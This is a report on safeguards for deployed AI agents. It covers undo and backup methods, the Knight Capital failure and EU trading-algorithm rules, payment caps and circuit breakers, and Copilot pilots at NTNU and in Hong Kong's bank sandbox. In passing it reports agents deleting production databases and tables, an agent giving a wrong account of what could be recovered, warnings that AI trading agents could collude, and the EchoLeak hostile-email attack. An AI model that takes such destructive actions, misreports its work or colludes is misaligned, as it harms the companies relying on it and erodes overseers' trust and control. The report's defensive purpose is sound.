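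A database transaction can't take back an e-mail or a payment either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by whether they can be undone and counts a settled payment as irreversible. The company can only compensate, for example by asking for the money back or sending a correction. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) automates this with software that logs every tool call and, after a failure, looks for an action that offsets each one. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. This default fails open, so if a developer forgets to specify a refund for the payment tool, the software won't try to reverse a wrong payment.

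*CoAgent* (2026) describes a more cautious design for several agents working at once. Before a tool changes anything, it saves what is needed to undo the change, such as a full copy of a database it is about to delete. Developers mark outgoing mail and payments as unrecoverable, and the system holds these back until the agents ahead in the order have committed their work. This delay guards against conflicts between agents, but a wrong payment still goes out once the earlier agents have committed.

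With delayed deletion, a record disappears from view at once but stays recoverable for a set time. Railway's control panel, which people normally use, already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. The older programming interface that the PocketOS agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and extended it to backups. Delayed deletion does not protect against overwriting. If an agent replaces a correct account number with a wrong one, it has not deleted a record, so delayed deletion keeps no copy of the correct number.

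Backups can restore overwritten data as well as a whole lost database, but only if the agent's credentials don't give it access to them. The insurer could keep them in a separate account that no AI component can log in to. Changes made since the last backup would still be lost. Backups also copy any errors in the data, so if the insurer keeps each backup for 28 days and notices an error on day 29, every remaining backup contains it.

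Backups can also fail. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the edited version of a reality series in 2026 and had to edit it again, which delayed the premiere until 2027. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reported that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 denied rumours that an AI agent was to blame.

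Practising a restore reveals such faults before a real loss. Once a month, someone at the insurer might restore a backup to a spare machine, check a sample of claims and note how long it took. The staff then know what they can recover and don't have to rely on an agent's answer, which was wrong in the Replit case. A rehearsal cannot bring back data that no backup contains. Companies will have to measure their own recovery times, because *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found little work on undoing agents' mistakes and no figures on how quickly systems recover.

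### 4,000 wrongly closed claims

Suppose the insurer's agent misreads a new rule and closes 4,000 open claims at 10:00, and a handler notices at 14:00. In those four hours, staff and customers have made about 150 legitimate changes an hour to the database, 20 of which record payments. They have also changed 60 of the wrongly closed claims, for example by adding an invoice.

The insurer should stop the agent, then copy the database in its present state. According to Replit's instructions for restoring a live database, a user who has gone back to an earlier moment can go back further but not forward again. If the insurer restored the database without a copy, it would lose the day's work and the evidence of what the agent did.

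The safeguards the company set up beforehand determine what it can recover. The 10:00 snapshot may already contain some of the closures, so the last reliable one is from 9:00.

| Method | The 4,000 claims | Legitimate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole database from the 9:00 snapshot | All open again | 750 lost, including the records of 100 payments |
| Copy only the status of these claims from the 9:00 snapshot | 3,940 open again at once, 15 of them with an outdated status; 60 after a person checks them | Kept, apart from those 15 status changes |
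| Reverse the agent's entries in the change log | 3,940 open again at once; 60 after a person checks them | Kept |
| Cancel the closures during a 24-hour hold | Never closed | Kept |

**Hourly snapshots** are the crudest method if the insurer restores everything. Losing payment records is especially dangerous. The bank has paid 100 customers, but the restored database lists their claims as unpaid, so the agent might pay them again. PocketOS had a similar problem while it relied on a three-month-old backup, which didn't include its newest customers even though the payment company Stripe was still billing them. The insurer would have to compare its records with the bank's before restarting payments.

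Some databases keep a continuous history in addition to snapshots. By default, Replit's can be restored to any second of the past seven days. With a history like this, the insurer could return to 9:59:59 and lose 600 legitimate changes instead of 750, but the lost changes would still include 80 payments.

It is usually better to open the snapshot beside the live database and copy back only what the agent changed. The 15 outdated entries in the table are claims whose status somebody legitimately changed after the snapshot, between 9:00 and 10:00.

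**A change log** avoids that problem because it records the old value, the new value, the time and the account responsible for every change. A program can go through the agent's 4,000 entries and restore each old value if nobody has changed the claim since. It passes the other 60 to a handler, who can decide whether a claim that received a new invoice at 11:00 should return to its earlier status. The agent needs its own account, because otherwise its changes look the same as staff changes, and it must not be able to edit the log.

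**A 24-hour hold** delays each closure the agent schedules until the next day. When the insurer cancels all 4,000 closures at 14:00, the claims are still open, so staff have been able to keep working on them and nobody has to restore anything. The software should also cancel a scheduled closure if anyone changes the claim in the meantime, because the agent decided without the new information.

The hold is also the only one of these methods that can stop the letters, so they have to wait as long as the closures do. If the insurer's system tells customers about a closure immediately, 4,000 people will have received a wrong letter by 14:00. Snapshots and logs can correct the database, but the insurer would still have to write to everyone again, and some customers may already have complained or thrown away their receipts.

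A hold expires even if nobody has checked the closures. If the agent makes the same mistake on Friday evening, the closures take effect on Saturday evening, before the staff return. The insurer should count the hold in working hours, and someone should receive a daily total of scheduled closures. A jump from the usual 200 to 4,000 is easy to notice, and a cap on closures per hour would have stopped the agent much earlier. Five wrong closures among 200 would probably go unnoticed, so the insurer also needs the change log.

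### When delay costs too much

Some would object that holds, approvals and extra copies take back much of the speed and savings that companies seek from automation. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on a team who had switched off their agents' approval requests because the interruptions slowed them down. Two of the agents later deleted tables in production systems. No harm resulted, because both were temporary tables that the developers had created themselves and intended to rebuild. A mandatory wait would only have delayed legitimate work. The paper still treats the set-up as a security weakness, because no independent control would have stopped the same agents from deleting a table that mattered.

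The technical part of these safeguards can add little delay. Chen and colleagues found that Cordon undid changes within a few thousandths of a second. Tasks finished about a quarter faster than with an ordinary agent, but this figure leaves out time spent waiting for human approval. Replit charges for the storage that extra copies use. For apps that do not need to return to an exact second, it suggests combining a short continuous history with daily backups. The main burden is on people's time, so the objection is strongest where an action is frequent, small and easy to correct.

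For the insurer, this includes sorting mail, drafting replies and adding notes to a claim. The agent can do these immediately if a change log records them. It can also make small payments immediately, even though they are irreversible. Suppose the insurer pays 300 claims a day of about €100 each, and 1% are wrong. A one-day hold would save at most €300 a day, if someone found all three errors. The other 297 customers would wait a day for money they are owed, although speed is a main reason for automating such claims.

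The objection is weak for deletions. A deleted record can vanish from the screen immediately while a hidden copy remains for a month, so nobody has to wait. One exception is data that a customer has a legal right to have erased, so hidden copies and backups need an end date. Closing a claim is rarely urgent, and most customers would not notice a day's delay. Delaying large payments and changes of bank account does inconvenience honest customers. But a single error there can cost more than months of small ones, and once the money has left, the insurer depends on the recipient to return it.

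## Limits, kill switches and controlled release: the rules for trading algorithms

Since the insurer may never recover a wrong payment, it has to limit how many can go out before somebody notices. Stock-trading firms had this problem long before language models, because their software can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read an alert. The law therefore requires them to control their algorithms, and EU rules specify separate testing, limited release and a way to stop the algorithms. The best-known failure, at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012, involved software without any AI. The damage came from speed and missing limits, and an AI component that makes payments can have both problems.

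### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled the case, traces the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
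2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on its eight SMARS servers for a trading programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation.
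4. From 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff generally did not read such messages.
5. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders for customers whose purchases or sales were already complete.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute of the failure.

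Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they rolled the seven healthy servers back to the earlier code, which still contained the defective Power Peg function, and this activated it there as well.

Most of Knight's controls applied before orders reached SMARS, and none compared the orders leaving it with those entering. An internal account that collected unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

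Knight's compliance department had earlier concluded that these controls satisfied the SEC's market access rule, after listing them and confirming that they worked. It had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The insurer would repeat this mistake if it tested only whether its approval screen works. It should start from possible failures, such as a component that pays the same claim a thousand times, and check what would stop each one. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

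### The EU's rules, article by article

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets detailed requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm. These requirements closely match the controls Knight lacked, although the regulation did not apply to Knight and does not cover an insurer's claims payments.

| Article | What a firm must do | What happened at Knight |
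|---|---|---|
| 5 | Test an algorithm before use and after a substantial update, and have a designated person authorise its release | Nobody retested Power Peg after the change in 2005 |
| 7 | Test in an environment separate from production | In 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million |
| 8 | Set limits before release on securities, orders, positions and trading venues | Knight installed the code in stages but had no automatic cap on the firm's total exposure |
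| 9 and 10 | Review algorithms and controls every year, and test systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months | Reviews did not consider a fault in SMARS |
| 11 | Have a designated person review each material change to production | Nobody noticed the missed server |
| 12 | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally |
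| 15 | Block orders that exceed set limits before they leave | Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the exchanges |
| 16 | Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds | Knight relied on people watching a screen |

Knight installed its new trading programme on servers in stages over several days, but the programme started on all of them on the same morning, so the staging did not protect the firm. Under Article 8, a controlled release has to limit what the software can do once it is active. The insurer could begin with 20 spoiled-food claims a day, each under €100, and raise these limits as handlers confirm the results.

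Article 15 requires hard limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages. A firm must also count how often it repeats a strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), does not count a limit as hard if a trader can override the block, even with a colleague's consent. It also recommends soft limits at lower thresholds, which warn the trader and require an active response.

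Limits on single orders would probably have missed the fault at Knight, since each order was a piece of a small customer order. ESMA therefore expects firms to compare the running total of the pieces with the original order, which would catch such a loop. The insurer needs the same check, because ten payments of €300 for one claim would each pass its €1,000 limit.

The kill switch in Article 12 works only on orders that have not yet gone through, so it cannot reverse a completed trade. To use it selectively, a firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. Article 2 requires compliance staff to always have access to the switch or be in contact with somebody who does.

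Firms' controls still vary in reliability despite these rules. After a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices, hit Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national supervisors examined firms' pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had them, but that practices differed and were not always robust. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025, notes that a 2018 review had already asked for improvements in areas such as the documentation of development and testing. The law firm Reed Smith's *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists inconsistent testing records and unclear ownership of controls among the weaknesses found in 2025.

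### What supervisors have said about AI

The EU regulation does not mention AI, but ESMA's briefing explains how to apply the regulation to it. Firms should consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component, and should watch for small adjustments that add up to an untested material change. They should also consider AI-generated trading signals when setting limits. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. For the insurer, this would mean retesting whenever the supplier changes the model, and having its own kill switch. ESMA notes that AI-based trading is currently not a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so the Act's stop requirement for high-risk uses does not cover it.

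The Bank of England has gone further in questioning whether existing rules are enough. *Agents of change*, a speech by deputy governor Breeden (2026), discussed agents that trade and make payments. Seers (2026) reported that she thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a human in the loop for every agent action, and that the Bank was considering kill switches for a whole market. Popowicz (2026) reported that the Bank's governor called in September for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation.

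Market-wide measures are worth considering partly because a firm's own limits apply only to its own trading. A hundred agents could each stay within their limits and still cause a crash by selling at the same time. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that AI agents could collude and amplify price swings.

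### How a cap bounds the insurer's loss

If nobody can react quickly enough, a cap determines the size of the loss:

maximum loss = payments per minute × highest amount per payment × minutes until someone stops them

Suppose the insurer's component goes into a loop at 18:00 and keeps paying €100. The payment software can handle 1,200 payments a minute, which is slow compared with Knight's system. The insurer normally pays 300 claims a day, or about €30,000.

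| Time until someone stops it | No cap | Five payments a minute | Five a minute and €60,000 in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | €1.2 million | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| 45 minutes | €5.4 million | €22,500 | €22,500 |
| 14 hours, until staff return | €100.8 million | €420,000 | At most €60,000 |

The per-minute cap gives staff time to react during the day, and the 24-hour cap covers the hours when nobody is there. The component can pay at most €1,000 at a time without a handler. If every payment were that size, the loss after 45 minutes would be €225,000 with only the per-minute cap and €60,000 with both caps.

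On a normal day, honest customers would hardly notice the limits, because 300 payments over eight hours is fewer than one a minute. After a storm, 2,000 claims might arrive at once, and at five payments a minute the last customer would wait almost seven hours. The 24-hour cap would hold most of these payments until someone raised it, so the insurer should decide beforehand who may raise it and what they must check.

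The cap belongs in ordinary software between the component and the bank, where the component cannot change it. The cap does not catch occasional wrong payments, and a fraudster who submits five false claims a day would stay far below it. Caps work best for harm that a program can count. The insurer can limit the number of letters its component sends, but a single letter that makes a promise can be expensive.

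### The circuit breaker as an algorithm

A cap slows a runaway process, while a circuit breaker stops it after repeated failures. The software version resembles the electrical one, and "closed" means that requests can flow. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising it. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

1. **Closed.** Requests go through as usual, and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens and a timer starts.
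2. **Open.** The breaker refuses every request immediately, without trying it. When the waiting time is over, it becomes half-open.
3. **Half-open.** The breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes and resets the count. If any of them fails, it opens again and the timer restarts.

Suppose the insurer's fraud-screening service crashes at 20:00. With a threshold of five failures in a row, the breaker opens after the fifth failed check, and new claims wait in a queue. At 20:10 the breaker lets one claim through as a trial, which fails, so it waits another ten minutes. The next trial succeeds and the breaker closes. Testing with one claim in this half-open state also keeps the recovering service from receiving the entire queue at once.

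Thresholds have to suit the amount of traffic. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) gives the defaults of one widely used software library, which opens the breaker for five seconds if there are at least 100 requests within 30 seconds and 10% of them fail. The insurer handles 300 claims a day, so a breaker with these settings would almost never open. Counting consecutive failures works better at that volume.

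The designer must also define what counts as a failure. Most breakers count technical errors, such as a service that does not answer. Such a breaker would not have helped Knight, because the exchanges accepted and executed the unwanted orders. A model that pays the wrong customer also produces no error message. The insurer's breaker should therefore also count payments without an open claim, totals above the approved amount and corrections by handlers.

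Automatic recovery suits a crashed service, which somebody may have restarted in the meantime. But an agent that has misread a rule will probably still misread it ten minutes later, and a few trial payments might happen to be correct. For such faults, the breaker should stay open until a person finds the cause and resets it. Article 15 also leaves the restart to a person after too many repetitions, though it does not require them to find the cause first.

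### When stopping does harm

Stopping a trading system is enough only if it is safe to do nothing afterwards. When Knight's orders stopped, the firm still held unwanted positions worth billions of dollars, whose value changed with market prices. Selling everything at once could have moved prices further against it. During the failure, the prices of 37 stocks had already moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Article 14 therefore requires firms to have a way to manage open orders and positions after a shutdown, and to shut down without disrupting the market. For a trading firm, the safe state is usually one in which it sends no new automated orders while people gradually reduce its positions.

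In a hospital, stopping a system can be more dangerous than letting it continue. For example, if software adjusts the dose from a patient's insulin pump and the pump stops when the software does, the patient's blood sugar can rise to a dangerous level. If the pump continues at the last dose, that dose may be wrong. A safer design returns to a basic rate that a doctor has set for this patient and calls a nurse.

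Unpaid claims do less immediate harm, but some customers need the money for food or repairs. The insurer should keep accepting and confirming claims while it holds automatic payments, and let handlers pay urgent ones by hand. A handler who needs ten minutes per claim can process 48 in an eight-hour day. Two handlers would process 96 of the usual 300 daily claims, so the backlog would grow by 204 a day and reach 1,020 after five days. To keep up, the insurer would need seven trained handlers, and it has to arrange for them before launch. According to Seers, the Bank of England is considering a similar fallback, in which one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

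Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Microsoft suggests that an open breaker can record requests and replay them later. The insurer should store the original claims instead of the component's proposed payments, since a faulty component may have got the payments wrong. Every payment needs a unique number that the payment software accepts only once. Otherwise, replaying the requests could pay customers twice if a handler has already paid them by hand, or if the system stopped after sending the money but before recording it.

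## Testing an assistant on real company data before adoption: the NTNU pilot of Copilot

A trading firm can test its limits with invented orders, away from production, but invented files are less useful for testing an office assistant because they do not show which real files too many people can open. In spring 2024 the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tried Microsoft 365 Copilot on the real accounts of up to 15 people before deciding whether to adopt it. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, gave the university legal guidance through its regulatory sandbox. NTNU concluded that it was not ready to give Copilot to everyone, partly because its data was not in good enough order.

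### How the pilot worked

NTNU has about 9,000 employees and 43,000 students. Many of them wanted AI tools, and tighter funding made saving time attractive. In November 2023, the month Microsoft launched Copilot for its office programs, the university discussed such tools with the unions and decided on small trials under controlled conditions. NTNU announced the pilot as a way to find out what privacy rules require of a public body that uses such an assistant. The project manager, Heine Skipenes, pointed out that Copilot could reach all of a person's files, e-mails and chats.

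The pilot had two phases, as Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues report in *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024). In the first, five administrators from the IT department looked for security problems, especially over-shared data, which more people can open than should. They closed several areas to Copilot. Once they considered Copilot safe enough for practical work, five more users joined, and later another five.

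The university's data protection officer, its independent adviser on privacy law, wanted the first five testers to clean up beforehand by going through their files and checking what else their accounts could reach. They were also supposed to warn colleagues before using Copilot on anything that concerned them. The testers replied that they could not realistically review their tens of thousands of e-mails and chats. The project manager accepted this because the messages were almost certainly about work and none of the testers had ever handled personnel matters. A company can hardly expect its entire staff to clean up by hand if five IT specialists with fairly harmless mailboxes can't.

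NTNU had a list of 376 administrative procedures and picked 15 that involved only information it could make public. NTNU and Datatilsynet then chose three kinds of work to examine closely: researching and drafting a report, summarising a meeting, and answering enquiries by e-mail. Datatilsynet asked the testers to compare doing each task with Word alone, with the usual Microsoft programs and with Copilot. It also asked them to repeat the tests and have different people run them, to see whether the answers varied. NTNU had to change its plans because Copilot did not support Norwegian until the practical phase was nearly over.

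The pilot restricted testers' tasks more than the data Copilot could reach. NTNU wanted to limit Copilot itself as little as possible, so a harmless question could still bring up other material from the tester's account.

In the pilot, Copilot could condense large files in minutes where a person might have needed days, and it was most useful to people who already knew the task and could spot its mistakes. It did not distinguish drafts from final documents, and its references were unreliable. Checking the result sometimes took longer than doing the job by hand. Testers could also ask what mood a named colleague was in. Copilot answered within seconds and tended to confirm whatever the question implied, and the colleague had no way of finding out that someone had asked.

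Skipenes and colleagues wrote much of their report with Copilot's help, but people checked the text. They present it as an account of their experience rather than a scientific study.

### Access faults that nobody had noticed

Copilot can create new risk even though it checks permissions and retrieves only material the employee can already open. Many files that employees had permission to open had stayed private because finding them took more time than anyone was willing to spend. During the project, NTNU repeatedly heard the opposite view, that Copilot creates no new risk since it respects existing permissions.

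Datatilsynet's *Copilot med personvernbriller på* ("Copilot with privacy glasses on", 2024) describes a case at the University of Oslo in which every employee could open job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments. The university argued that harm was unlikely because staff would have had to search for the files or find them by chance. Datatilsynet normally gives this argument some weight, but not where employees have Copilot, which easily retrieves material from obscure places. In Datatilsynet's experience, such access faults are very common.

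A manager at the insurer might have saved a draft list of redundancies in a project folder that all 600 employees can open. Nobody opens it for three years. Then a claims handler asks the assistant what changes are planned in her department, and it summarises the list in its answer. She has done nothing wrong, and neither the permission check nor the model has malfunctioned.

*Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), from IBD, the security service for Dutch municipalities, raises the same problem with documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. It adds that Copilot can reach poorly restricted documents even if the user lacks access to them. This contradicts Datatilsynet's account, unless IBD means documents that users can open but should not be able to.

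Even with correct permissions, Copilot can mix information from cases that should be kept separate when the same employee has access to them. If someone applies for two jobs at NTNU, the university has to assess each application separately, even if the same employee handles both. Copilot can search both at once and use a judgement about one in assessing the other. The insurer would have the same problem if a handler could open both a customer's claim for spoiled food and her earlier injury claim, which includes medical reports.

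### What to prepare

Datatilsynet doubts that anyone can use Copilot responsibly and lawfully without considerable preparation. This starts with mapping what data the company holds, where it is, and who can open it. The GDPR, the EU data protection law that also applies in Norway, already requires companies to keep a record of the purposes for which they use personal data. Datatilsynet recommends going through this record entry by entry to decide where an assistant would be suitable. If Copilot can reach sensitive personal data, the company must label that data, at least document by document.

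The company can then correct permissions so that each person's access follows from their role. If a search finds 40,000 files open to everyone at the insurer, checking each for one minute would take one person 83 working days. Closing the folders first and reopening those that people ask for would be quicker, and would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default. The insurer would also have to repeat the search regularly, because employees will keep saving files in the wrong place. NTNU, which has more than 70,000 users, called it "utopian" to rely on telling them all what to do, and assumed that if something is possible, somebody will do it.

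Some data stores are better kept away from the assistant altogether. NTNU found that it could exclude Teams chats and identified a form of encryption that keeps Copilot out of individual files, but it could not exclude users' mailboxes. Datatilsynet wanted Microsoft to add a setting for this, because a company has practically no control over what people's e-mails contain. The rule against outside mail that Microsoft has been testing since June 2026 would meet only part of this request.

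A company can also limit functions and users, for instance by switching off web search. Recording meetings makes summaries possible but may keep some people from speaking freely. NTNU suggested considering whether managers responsible for staff should go without Copilot, so that they cannot use it to assess employees. It expected this to be controversial because those managers would fall behind technically.

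Logging helps a company check how people use the assistant, but it also creates a privacy problem. Copilot saves questions and answers in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, which authorised administrators can search. Datatilsynet thinks this log probably falls under a Norwegian ban on monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment. The ban has exceptions for running the network and for uncovering security breaches. Before employees start using the assistant, a company should therefore decide why it keeps the log, who may read it and when to delete it. NTNU could not establish whether employees who delete their history also delete the copy that administrators can see.

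NTNU also advises planning how to withdraw a tool before adopting it. The plan should state what would end the tool's use, such as a price rise or a change that makes it unlawful, and who can make that decision. Somebody has to watch for such changes, because Microsoft activates many new functions by default. Its announcements can fill tens of pages a week. Planning the withdrawal also lets a company try a tool sooner, because it can easily stop using it.

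### The impact assessment

The GDPR's formal instrument for making these decisions before launch is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 requires one if a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and names new technology as a particular concern. These rights and freedoms include freedom from discrimination as well as privacy. Datatilsynet considers that generative AI will normally require a DPIA when it handles personal data.

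The assessment must contain at least four elements. Suppose the insurer wants claims handlers to use a general office assistant to summarise claims for spoiled food:

| Article 35 requires | The insurer might write |
|---|---|
| A systematic description of the processing and its purpose | A handler asks for a summary so that she can decide the claim faster. The assistant reads the claim, searches her mailbox and logs the exchange. |
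| An assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate | It saves about four minutes a claim. A narrow tool that reads only the claim would save almost as much. |
| An assessment of the risks to people | The summary leaves out an invoice, and a customer loses money. Another customer's medical report turns up in an answer. |
| Measures against those risks | The handler opens the invoice before refusing a claim. Injury claims stay out of the assistant's reach. |

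The second row should change the insurer's plan. Datatilsynet explains that processing is necessary only if the company cannot reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively by less intrusive means. A tool confined to the claim would be nearly as effective, and it would also remove the risk from the medical reports.

If the insurer still preferred the general assistant and could not stop it from accessing those reports, the risk would remain high. The insurer would then have to drop the plan or consult the data protection authority before starting, as Article 36 requires. Datatilsynet's first advice in that situation is not to use Copilot for the task.

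The handler's check also has to be genuine. The GDPR largely prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and Datatilsynet warns that a decision can fall under this ban if the employee relies blindly on Copilot. Someone who approves 60 summaries an hour without opening an invoice would come close to relying on it blindly.

NTNU's own assessment contained 41 measures for reducing risk and dealt with 22 questions that an earlier assessment of the test phase had left open. Datatilsynet nevertheless found that it did not meet Article 35, because it examined Copilot as a whole and not any specific use. What happens to the data depends on the task. Drafting a report may involve no personal data until Copilot searches for related e-mails, while a meeting summary requires recording the participants' voices.

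Datatilsynet says one DPIA can cover several similar uses, so a large organisation doesn't need hundreds of them, and it recommends starting with a single role and its tasks. A harder problem is that employees use a general assistant for a new purpose with every question, so no assessment can list all the purposes in advance. Datatilsynet concedes that it has no complete answer and that full control is unrealistic, so it also wants companies to check afterwards how people used the tool. A narrow claims tool avoids most of this difficulty because its developers fix the purpose before launch.

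### The Dutch assessments from 2024 to 2026

A single university has little influence over Microsoft. NTNU noted that a customer has to accept the supplier's terms in full. In the Netherlands, two large buyers negotiated on behalf of many institutions: SURF, the IT cooperative for education and research, and SLM Rijk, which manages major software suppliers for the central government. Both worked with the consultancy Privacy Company on impact assessments of Copilot.

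In December 2024 SURF advised against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for the time being, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). In the same month, SLM Rijk's memo to the central government's IT managers, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), announced that the office had carried out its own assessment. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported that SURF's assessment ran to 213 pages and identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones. SURF offered to withdraw its advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the four high risks. Two months later the city of Amsterdam decided not to start a planned pilot, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* (2025).

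In September 2025 SURF moved from advising against Copilot to advising restraint. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) explains that Microsoft had taken or announced measures against all four high risks. Two of those risks fell to low and two to medium, leaving two medium and nine low risks in total.

One medium risk was that Copilot's answers could contain wrong or incomplete personal data. Microsoft had announced improvements to the user interface and introduced a filter against "workplace harms". Privacy Company wanted more information about the filters and a way for institutions to adjust them or switch them off. A filter that removes too much can also make an answer incomplete. The other medium risk was that Microsoft keeps technical data about people's use of the service for 18 months, with names replaced by codes. Privacy Company considered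 this period too long.

The low ratings applied only if institutions wrote a policy on generative AI, chose privacy-friendly settings, blocked access to Microsoft's search engine Bing and monitored the quality of work done with Copilot. SURF asked them to pass on complaints about inaccurate personal data. It also warned that it might raise the medium risks to high again if Microsoft did too little.

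In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Microsoft's own account of the May 2026 reassessment, its public sector lead Kimmijser (2026) writes that the recommendation is unchanged and responsible use "continues to be possible". If so, SURF's call for restraint also still applies. The two medium risks remain. On the first, Kimmijser points out that Copilot supports users and does not decide for them, so they have to review its output. This relies on a check that NTNU's testers sometimes found slower than the task itself. On the second, Microsoft evidently still allows itself the period of up to 18 months that Privacy Company criticised, and considers it lawful.

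Kimmijser also says the workplace filter should stop Copilot from drawing conclusions about employees from their messages. This addresses NTNU's finding about colleagues' moods, but he gives no figures on how well the filter works.

A reasonable argument against waiting until every risk is low is that employees may already be using AI tools their organisation does not provide. *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) reports that the University of Twente planned to start a pilot with 250 employees in late September 2026. Its security chief, Henk Swaters, said that many people there were already using AI that the university did not provide. Kimmijser makes a similar point about uncontrolled tools. That point suits Microsoft's interests, but it is consistent with what Swaters observed. Twente still wanted its data security fully in order before the pilot began.

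### What a small pilot cannot show

A few testers are enough to find some access faults. If a folder is open to everyone, any tester can open it, so testing five accounts is as effective as testing 5,000, provided that somebody asks about the right subject. But a few testers can easily miss files that are over-shared within a single department. An IT administrator, for example, may never see a patient list that too many people in the medical faculty can open. Even if tests of 15 randomly chosen accounts found no such fault, up to about 18% of all accounts could still have one, at 95% confidence. NTNU deliberately began with people who had no sensitive duties, which protected others during the test but made the most serious faults harder to find.

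Rare errors are just as easy to miss. Suppose the insurer's 15 testers ask 3,000 questions and receive no harmful answers. The true rate could still be about one in 1,000. If all 600 employees each asked ten questions a day, the insurer could get six harmful answers daily.

NTNU's testers also used Copilot in good faith, so the pilot provided little evidence about attacks such as EchoLeak, which depended on a hostile e-mail. The pilot lasted only one spring, which was too short to show how people's habits change. Other organisations told NTNU that arguments about recording meetings had died down after a while. Skipenes and colleagues point out that this does not prove people had become comfortable with being recorded, since those who objected may have stayed away.

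Copilot changes faster than most organisations can assess it. NTNU decided against publishing separate test results because they might soon be out of date. In Denmark, the state agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It completed the first version of their impact assessment of Copilot, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), on 1 December 2025. They issued a second version, 245 pages long, 12 weeks later.

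The insurer could run its recurring test questions from accounts in each department. It could also extend the assistant to one role at a time and repeat the search for over-shared files before each step. NTNU chose a gradual introduction, starting with selected roles.

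## Trying AI in a supervised test environment: Hong Kong's sandbox for banks

NTNU tested Copilot on real accounts, with a regulator's advice but without separate machines. In 2025, ten Hong Kong banks instead tested AI on a computing platform separate from their live systems, often with public, masked or invented data, while their supervisor followed the work. This kept the risk to customers low, but it also means the trials provide little evidence of how the systems would handle messy documents or attackers.

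### Supervision and a separate platform

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularised regulatory sandboxes in finance when it opened one in 2016, and EU law now provides for AI sandboxes too. In such a sandbox, a company tests something new on a limited scale while the authority watches, advises and learns what its rules should cover. Some authorities relax certain rules during the trial, while others only give guidance, as Datatilsynet did for NTNU. This supervision does not technically isolate the product, so if a supplier says it tested a product "in a sandbox", a buyer should ask whether that means advice, a confined computer or both.

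The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, launched its Generative AI Sandbox in 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. The HKMA gives the banks feedback, and Cyberport's supercomputing centre provides the computers they use to adapt and test their models. The banks' production systems run elsewhere, so a faulty answer in the sandbox does not change anyone's account.

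The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry*, published in October 2025, is the fullest account of the first trials. It does not explain how the platform keeps the banks apart or which outside connections it permits, so it does not show how strong the technical barrier is.

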